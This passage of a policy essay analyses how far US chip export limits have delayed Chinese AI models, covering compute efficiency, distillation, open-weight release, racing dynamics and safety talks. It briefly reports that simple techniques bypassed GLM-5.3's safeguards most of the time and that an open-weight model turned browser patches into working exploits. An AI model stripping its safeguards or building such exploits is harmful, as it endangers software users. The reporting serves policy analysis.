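The larger gap on private tests suggests that developers tune their models to the public ones, so three months is probably too low an estimate of the gap in general ability. The estimate also leaves out models that American companies have not released. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

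The same essay distinguishes the age of the American models that a Chinese model now matches from the time China will need to match today's best. In July, Kimi K3 matched American models that were about five months old. But on past trends, Moonshot and Z.ai would have needed almost nine months from April to reach Mythos Preview's general level, and Chinese models taken together would have needed about eleven.

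A gap of a few months can make a large difference while it lasts. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American testers tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in a browser component, it gained full control in none, while the best closed models averaged twenty. K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

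Three weeks after those results, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. Barry's figure suggests that GLM-5.3 is worse at this than the best closed models were by then. So Chinese developers, with less compute, have had fewer dangerous capabilities than the leading developers at any given time, but have acquired each one fairly soon after them.

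It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so GLM-5.2 narrowed it. But according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Z.ai's own chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the overall gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

### What better methods do to a fixed limit

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of using compute more efficiently. Any given level of ability requires less compute, so more actors can reach it. The actors with the most compute can also use the better methods to go further than before. These actors will therefore usually discover a new dangerous capability first, and have some time to prepare before others get it.

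A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of *r* each year, the number of chips needed for an equally capable model after *t* years is

chips = 29,000 ÷ rᵗ

| Yearly reduction | Where the rate comes from | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Moonshot's figure for Kimi K3 | 11,600 | 4,600 | 1,900 |
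| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 9,700 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 7,300 | 1,800 | 450 |

At 2025 prices, 29,000 H100s cost about $900 million, which only a few companies could spend on chips. Many companies and most governments could afford 3,200 H100s, which cost about $100 million.

The 2.5-fold figure is the most recent. Moonshot reports that changes to the model's architecture made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. The total improvement is probably larger, because better data and post-training (further training that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant) also help. For example, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*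 (2026).

DeepSeek's models show a similar trend. By Epoch AI's figures, its best model gained about four ECI points between May and December 2025, while its training compute hardly changed. scaling01 puts OpenAI's progress at about 14 points a year, so DeepSeek was improving more than half as fast without larger training runs. Threefold a year still seems a reasonable estimate, but the true rate could easily be twofold or fivefold.

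### Why the gap in ability is smaller than the gap in compute

Chinese developers have made good models with surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI considers its figures for the two American models below speculative.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
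| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

A cap on training FLOP evidently limits a model's ability only loosely. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 less than six months later with about 1/11 of the compute. If methods improve threefold a year, the delay explains only a 1.7-fold saving in compute, leaving a nearly sevenfold saving unexplained. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute, so xAI probably used its compute inefficiently.

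Epoch AI examined three ways a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute might keep up. Each can narrow the gap only if it helps that company more than it helps its rivals.

It isn't clear that inventing better algorithms helps developers with fewer chips catch up. A shortage of chips may encourage ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has had several good ones. But developers spend most of their compute on experiments, so richer companies can try more ideas and test them at larger scale. They can also pay researchers more. Some inventions save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which helps the companies that already have the most compute.

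Copying published research helps somewhat more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a company that understood a rival's method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Leading developers can copy published work too. Moonshot, for example, published a technical report and parts of its software infrastructure when it released Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

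The most useful shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This gives the developer examples of good reasoning without paying for the training behind them. DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model, which scores 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After training on R1's outputs, an existing model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

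Distillation takes fairly little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

Distillation can't explain all of Kimi K3's performance. The model's weak results in mathematics and cybersecurity could be a sign of distillation, as The Decoder suggests, though Moonshot may have trained it less for those subjects. The commentator thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude clearly accounts for some of K3's gains, but nowhere near all of them. He attributes many of them to the model's size, 2.8 trillion weights.

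Chinese developers have also obtained restricted chips. Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. According to news reports, Chinese developers trained models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite the ban on selling them to China. The reports are plausible, since Blackwell chips were widely available on the Chinese black market by mid-2025, but they don't establish how much of any model's training used those chips.

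A developer wouldn't have needed restricted chips for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's. About 1,700 H100s could complete one in 100 days, and Chinese companies lawfully own the equivalent of about a million H100s. Smuggled and rented chips probably matter more for experiments, serving customers and much larger models such as Kimi K3.

Better methods and distillation seem the most important of these explanations, and extra chips make both easier to use. American companies could limit distillation by watching for suspicious customers or keeping their best models private, which chip rules cannot do.

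### Training spread over many sites

A developer without enough large clusters might combine several small ones, but the sites would have to keep their copies of the model in sync. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds, but a training step may take only 20, so the chips would be idle most of the time. If each site instead trains alone for 100 steps before the sites combine their changes, the exchange adds an average of only 1.6 seconds per step. Google DeepMind's work on training with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth relies on this idea.

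Suppose a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of ten operators, keeping each cluster just below the threshold in the BIS rule on remote access. If splitting the work across sites did not slow training, the developer could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks, compared with more than a year on one of the clusters. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly 14 months. BIS would probably treat the sites as "linked data centres" because they would share a workload, but the operators might not know about one another.

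Very small sites are harder to combine because each needs enough memory for the whole model. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave at most 16 H100s unmonitored. Training typically takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 16 H100s can hold a model of about 80 billion weights. Kimi K3 is 35 times as large. The sites could split a larger model among them, but they would then have to exchange data constantly.

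Post-training is easier to spread across sites. Much of it consists of the model attempting problems, and each site can work on different problems, send back the results and occasionally download new weights. Judging by GLM-5.3, post-training alone can make a model considerably more dangerous. Spreading the work out mostly weakens rules that depend on detecting large clusters. It has less effect on limits on the total number of chips a country has, because it doesn't add any chips.

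### Open-weight release

Chip limits affect who can train a model, but once a developer publishes the weights, everyone else can use the model without training it. AISI points out that nobody can undo the release. People can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where its developer cannot monitor them. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

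Software companies sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A criminal group could afford that without owning any AI chips.

The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so 20 H100s would barely hold them. The nonprofit Mozilla recommends at least 64 chips to serve the model and says that, although it is open, most people who have the weights can't run it. But a group can rent 20 chips or use a company that hosts the model, and smaller models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports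 an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

Limiting China's chips would slow the spread of open-weight models only as long as nobody else published equally good ones. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If no Chinese company had published a model, the best open one might have been about three months less advanced. The difference could have been larger, since Amazon released Ergo only on 1 December and might have felt less pressure to release it without Chinese competition.

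### Licences for the models themselves

The United States has also tried to control exports of models. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but not to export published weights.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further with the order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone. Its licence requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and people using a model over the internet, who never receive its weights. On 23 June the administration was still debating how to release the two models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Raschka's data include a newer Anthropic model that the public could use by September, so the complete withdrawal did not become permanent.

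Such licences have a clear security benefit because a foreign developer cannot distil a model it cannot query. They also keep foreign criminals from using the model directly. But they deprive allied governments and companies of a tool for finding software flaws, and those allies can download a Chinese model instead. GLM-5.2, released in the same month as the order, could do much of the same work as American models released a few months earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries seek guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge, which is sensible advice for any government after the events of June.

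Licences could also make American models look less advanced than they are. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up partly because American companies held back their best models while the law was uncertain.

### How much delay the limits cause

A compute gap can be converted into a time gap if both sides improve at the same rate. If the leader has *k* times as much compute and "effective compute" grows *g*-fold a year, the follower's lag is

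lag in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. If efficiency triples each year and compute grows 2.5-fold, as chip sales have, *g* is 7.5. If compute instead grows fivefold, as it has in the largest training runs, *g* is 15.

| Compute advantage | Lag if g = 7.5 | Lag if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 14 months | 10 months |
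| Tenfold, reduced to 3.3-fold by distillation | 7 months | 5 months |
| Threefold | 6.5 months | 5 months |
| 1.5-fold | 2.4 months | 1.8 months |

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be 10 to 14 months behind. If distillation cuts the compute it needs to a third, the lag falls to between five and seven months, which is close to the measured gaps. The calculation is crude, but it shows that a developer can have far less compute than the leader and still be only slightly behind in ability.

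The limits account for only part of the compute gap. Based on the rough estimate of what China might otherwise have bought, they increased the American advantage in new compute in 2026 by a factor of 1.5 to 3, which would delay Chinese models by about two to six months. The delay to models already released is probably towards the lower end, because their developers also used chips bought in earlier years. Controls on chipmaking machines may add to the delay, while Beijing's own import restrictions cause some of the shortage. The evidence doesn't support a claim that the limits have put China years behind.

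Export limits have probably caused almost no delay so far for smaller countries and companies, because the Diffusion Rule's caps never applied and few of these countries would have trained a frontier model anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the compute for frontier systems, and that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Most governments and companies run out of money long before they reach an American chip limit. Stricter limits would matter most to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which can afford large clusters.

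The limits have no direct effect on terrorists and criminals, because they would not train a frontier model anyway. But the limits may indirectly delay the open-weight models that such groups use. That delay can't be much longer than the delay to the Chinese developers who publish the models, and it is shorter if American companies publish models nearly as good.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar open-weight models arrived. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI systems may be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

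### Compute for running models and for AI-led research

A shortage of chips limits China more than the gap in ability suggests, because running a trained model also takes chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips.

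Two countries with equally good models would therefore not be equally powerful if one had much more compute. With seven times as much, it could run about seven times as many copies to write software or look for weaknesses in the other's networks. thezvi mocks the idea of responding to good Chinese models by selling China the compute to run them and build better ones. That is a fair point for a government concerned about rivalry, but it matters much less for terrorism, since a small group may need only a few copies of a model to do serious harm.

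AI systems that do AI research could make compute even more important. A company with more chips can run more of these systems and more of the experiments they design, so its methods may improve faster than its rivals'. If the leader's methods began to improve sixfold a year while the follower's continued to improve threefold, a tenfold advantage in effective compute would grow to fortyfold in two years. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to become game-changing within a few years.

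AI can also help a developer that is short of chips use them more efficiently. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was already among the best models in July at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. A follower can also copy the leader's discoveries if the leader publishes them or sells access to the resulting models. An American company that wanted to keep the benefits of AI-led research to itself would have to guard its methods and restrict access to its best models. If it did, the chip limits would probably delay China by more than the current few months.

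## Weighing the risks the limits create

Chip limits have probably delayed Chinese models by a few months. Critics argue that the limits also make AI more dangerous, because they push the United States and China to hurry and make it harder for them to cooperate on safety. Other objections concern who gains power, who loses access and how China might retaliate.

### Racing

China may see the refusal to sell chips as an attempt to dominate it, and may respond by speeding up its own AI development. American developers and officials can then point to Chinese progress as a reason to hurry too, leaving everyone less time for testing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites a 2017 warning by Amodei, now a leading supporter of chip controls, that a US-China race could be a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes.

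In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts 9.5 miles ahead may as well run. Two runners who start side by side should call the race off if they can, because each could easily lose. By the same reasoning, the closer the United States and China are in the AI race, the more each gains from a truce.

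Supporters of chip limits face a difficulty here, because if the limits work, the United States moves further ahead and has less reason to want a truce. Goldstein and Salib accept that racing harder can be rational for a country that is well ahead, especially if each further advance is worth more than the last.

One answer is that rushing to build superintelligence, unlike running fast in a footrace, might destroy whoever does it. A leader who believes this would use a long lead to slow down. Katzke and Futerman think a well-informed government should believe it, because an AI system strong enough to overcome another superpower's military would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it.

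They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, use an older name for the same kind of game, the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The table gives invented values for one country's outcomes.

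| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, this country does better by holding back when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

Suppose chip limits leave China so short of compute that the United States would lose less if China cheated, and the 0 in the American table becomes 1. The United States then needs only p > 1/2 to hold back. China would lose more if a better-equipped United States cheated, and if its 0 becomes −1, it needs p > 3/4. The limits can make a truce easier for the United States to accept and harder for China, although racing also becomes less attractive to China if it has few chips. Inspections would make a truce easier for both to accept, because each could more easily believe that the other had stopped.

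All this assumes that racing alone is worse than a truce. If racing alone were worth 5, each country would do better by racing no matter what the other did, and trust would not help. Someone who sees the competition that way has a stronger reason to deny China chips.

A long lead could also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country has less reason to attack its rival's AI programme while it believes it can still win. One that has fallen hopelessly behind might sabotage data centres or strike chip factories before the leader finishes. Chinese models are only months behind, which probably keeps this danger low. The danger would grow if AI-led research turned the American advantage in compute into a much longer lead.

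There is little historical reason to expect the leading country to slow down. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but it kept testing and building bombs during the negotiations, which failed. In September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, President Trump said that the American lead in AI was a year or more and that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By most measurements, the lead is well under a year. If a president who believes it is that long still refuses to slow down, chip limits alone are unlikely to make the United States much more cautious.

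Companies have done slightly better. Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available, but it kept building stronger models.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes a different policy, that of dropping safety rules to win the race. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, and argues that no country should give up lasting protections for an advantage that disappears so quickly. Such comparisons may overstate the performance of Chinese models, which do better on public tests than on private ones, but the lead is short even on the higher estimates. Chip limits don't require weaker safety rules, so Abiri's argument counts against strict limits on China only when they are combined with deregulation at home, which wastes whatever time the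 limits gain.

The limits probably intensify the AI race only modestly. American companies compete fiercely with one another, and China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. There is also little direct evidence that a chip rule has made any developer cut its safety testing. The more serious problem is that the limits have hardly produced their supposed benefit, a more careful leader.

### Safety talks with China

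The Cairo Review essay, written in mid-2025, claims that American policy has blocked progress towards an international safety regime, which could not work without China. Since then, the American and Chinese governments have begun talking about AI safety while tightening controls.

After the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Fudan University (2026) judged the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less sure what the new channels would deliver. In September the leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that a dialogue had begun and said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Scher and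 colleagues recommended a channel of this kind as one of the first steps toward a treaty.

The remote access rule came out days later. On 17 November China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and accused Washington of interfering with China's scientific cooperation with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

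Even so, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, so it may not be very binding.

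The two militaries also met in Shanghai that week to discuss safety at sea and in the air (Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026)). UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that these meetings stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and resumed twenty months later, in April 2024. The second set of American chip rules, introduced six months before the talks resumed, did not prevent them from resuming.

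Some people in the region are more pessimistic. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see infighting in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to. On her account, confusion about American policy matters at least as much as its strictness.

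So far the two sides have agreed mostly to measures that require them to give up little. An incident channel doesn't require anyone to open a data centre to inspectors, and Trump said in September that he didn't want to "open it up" while America was ahead. China might have offered more without the limits, but its conduct in 2026 doesn't show whether it would have.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that several Chinese institutions do work similar to a government safety institute's, and that some of their senior staff have voiced concern about planetary-scale risks and support international cooperation. Many of these people have little influence over chip policy, but a future agreement would need their expertise. Careless use of the controls, or of the label "safety", could drive them away.

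The RAND commentary also gives a good precedent for combining controls with cooperation. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union while CoCom was restricting exports of other advanced technology to the Soviets. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped, and the lack of such contact hindered the United States when it considered similar help for China and Pakistan.

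AI safety methods are harder to share safely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and the same method can teach it to repeat government propaganda. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. RAND therefore suggests starting with risk management, incident reporting, and "red lines" that mark when a model's abilities call for more concern. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations require it in some form.

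Washington could also bargain with the limits. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* judges that Beijing wants to prevent new export controls, so a promise not to add them has some value. The trade truce of late 2025 is a precedent, in which Washington shelved its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies and China shelved the rare-earth controls it had imposed in reply.

But Washington gave up that control to restore mineral supplies and gained nothing for AI safety. CNA also reports that Trump has suggested letting China buy Blackwell chips within a few years, when Nvidia has something better. If China expects to get the chips anyway, it has little reason to accept inspections in return. If the president had no power to lift the ban in the pending defence bill, however, he couldn't offer China chips in return for inspections. Congress could improve the ban by allowing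 a waiver in return for safety commitments that inspectors can verify.

Goldstein and Salib would replace denial with a joint US-Chinese laboratory, with one chief executive from each country, equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, and neither would have a reason to strike before the other caught up. Each would still have to be confident that the other was not secretly running a better laboratory. Goldstein and Salib hope that checks on only the best models would be enough. Current politics make the proposal unlikely, and it would put extraordinary power in one organisation.

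### Concentration of power

Having fewer owners of compute makes regulation easier, but it also leaves fewer organisations able to challenge the strongest one. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system powerful enough to give one state dominance abroad would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. A race to build such a system increases this danger because developers work quickly and in secret, so legislatures and the public may learn what they have built too late to influence it. The Cairo Review essay predicts that companies will keep their most capable models private, leaving even allied governments unable to judge how advanced those models are.

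Chip limits account for only a small part of today's concentration. If China had bought enough chips to cut the American advantage from 7:1 to 4:1, and other countries' share had stayed the same, the United States would still have about 66% of the world's AI compute, compared with 72% now. The enormous cost of chips and data centres contributes much more. Several American companies also compete at the frontier, so a chip that China cannot buy doesn't necessarily go to the largest of them.

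However, some features of the American rules, such as the licence exemption for recipients with an American parent company, favour large companies. A government could offer that exemption to any operator that accepts the same audits, wherever it is based.

Supporters of the limits sometimes reply that it is better for American companies to hold this power than the Chinese state, because courts, elections and a free press can restrain the companies. That is a fair reply when the chips would otherwise go to the Chinese state, but not when they would go to a Brazilian university. Having fewer owners improves oversight only if someone inspects them, and American export rules require no safety testing from a company that buys its chips at home. For now, the limits therefore concentrate compute slightly without providing the oversight that might justify that concentration.

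### Research and public services in poorer countries

The five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out as diversion risks are not among the world's poorest. The older restrictions also apply to some poorer countries, because the arms-embargo list includes Haiti, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A university in Kinshasa that wanted a single server with eight H100s would face the same strict rules as Tencent.

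In most such places, the limits are probably not the main obstacle. A server of that kind cost about $250,000 in 2025, and it needs reliable electricity and people who can maintain it. But a licence application takes about as much work for eight chips as for 8,000, so it burdens small buyers most. Researchers can often rent chips instead, if they have the money and a good internet connection and the law lets their data leave the country.

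There is little direct evidence of how much research the licence requirements have prevented. Refused applications would show only part of it, because a hospital that expects a refusal may never apply. The Cairo Review essay criticises the designers of American policy for dwelling on speculative military dangers and hardly mentioning the benefits of AI in health care, climate science and green technology. The criticism seems fair for small purchases, since the chips a hospital needs would contribute almost nothing to a frontier training run.

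The limits may also affect which countries join future safety agreements. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A government that resents how Washington classifies countries will find such offers more attractive and may be slower to join an American-led scheme for tracking chips.

The simplest remedy is an exception for small orders by universities, hospitals and public bodies. An institution limited to 100 H100s in total would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. It could reach 10²³ FLOP, the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models, in about a month, so the exception would need some conditions. BIS could require buyers to report the chips and follow ordinary biosafety rules for sensitive work.

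### Retaliation and Taiwan

In December 2024, China responded to wider American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These materials are used in products ranging from chips to military equipment. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites US government estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony.

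China suspended most of the ban after the truce of late 2025, and on 24 November 2026, despite the new American rule, it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to American military users has stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*. A separate pause on China's rare-earth controls expires on 10 January. These short extensions let Beijing retaliate simply by letting them expire, which Zhao Minghao of Fudan University calls a "re-escalation switch".

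China could also pressure American companies operating there, for example through regulatory reviews. Other measures are harder to connect with chips. On 30 November China announced export controls on some advanced robots, but The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* describes them as a response to American restrictions on robots. The next day, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*, China's commerce ministry again criticised the remote access rule but announced no retaliation for it.

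Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, with its limits on chipmaking machines, is likely to be "a pretty big red line" for China. If the president signs the defence bill with the act in it this month, China will have to decide about both pauses within weeks.

Retaliation can weaken the limits as well as hurt the economy. In 2025 China's rare-earth controls helped push Washington to back down in the trade war. If Beijing can get a chip rule lifted by withholding minerals, it doesn't need to offer anything on AI safety. A government that wants its limits to last should find other sources of these minerals before tightening the limits. That takes years, and until then each new rule should be important enough to justify the risk of a shortage.

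A conflict over Taiwan is less likely but would be far worse. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there, and the Cairo Review essay warns that China might move against the island if it believed American companies were using those chips to get close to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Chip limits could add to the temptation because they widen the American lead and leave China with less to lose if the factories stop. TSMC has just halted many advanced orders from Chinese designers, and Huawei gets its chips from SMIC on the mainland.

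This is an argument about motives, and there is no public evidence that chip rules have changed Chinese plans for Taiwan. Beijing's claim to the island is much older than AI, and a war could hurt China far more than stopping a chip factory would help it. Destroying TSMC's factories would also not affect the millions of chips already in American data centres. But if Chinese leaders came to believe the United States was about to gain permanent military dominance, they might accept losses that would otherwise deter them. American officials make that belief more likely when they present the limits as a way to win a final race.

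### Warning signs and changes of design

| Risk | Sign that it is happening | Change that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hurry | Developers shorten safety tests after a rival's release, or officials defend weaker rules by pointing to the race | Require testing of frontier models at home as well as limiting chips abroad |
| Safety talks fail | China cancels AI meetings or stops using the incident channel, and gives chip rules as the reason | Keep safety talks separate from trade disputes, and publish the commitments that would earn an easing of the limits |
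| A few companies gain unchecked power | Their share of compute rises while no outsider inspects their largest data centres | Require independent audits, and offer the American companies' licence exemption to any operator that accepts them |
| Poorer countries lose research and public services | Universities and hospitals wait months for licences, give up or stop applying | Exempt small orders by public bodies, with reporting and safeguards for dangerous biological work |
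| China withholds minerals | China lets its pause on rare-earth controls end on 10 January or its pause on the minerals ban end on 27 January | Develop other supplies first, and make fewer but more important changes to the rules |
| China attacks Taiwan or AI facilities | Chinese officials or military writers describe chip factories and data centres as targets, or sabotage attempts increase | Spread chip production across more countries, give notice of large training runs, and agree on inspections before either side has a decisive lead |
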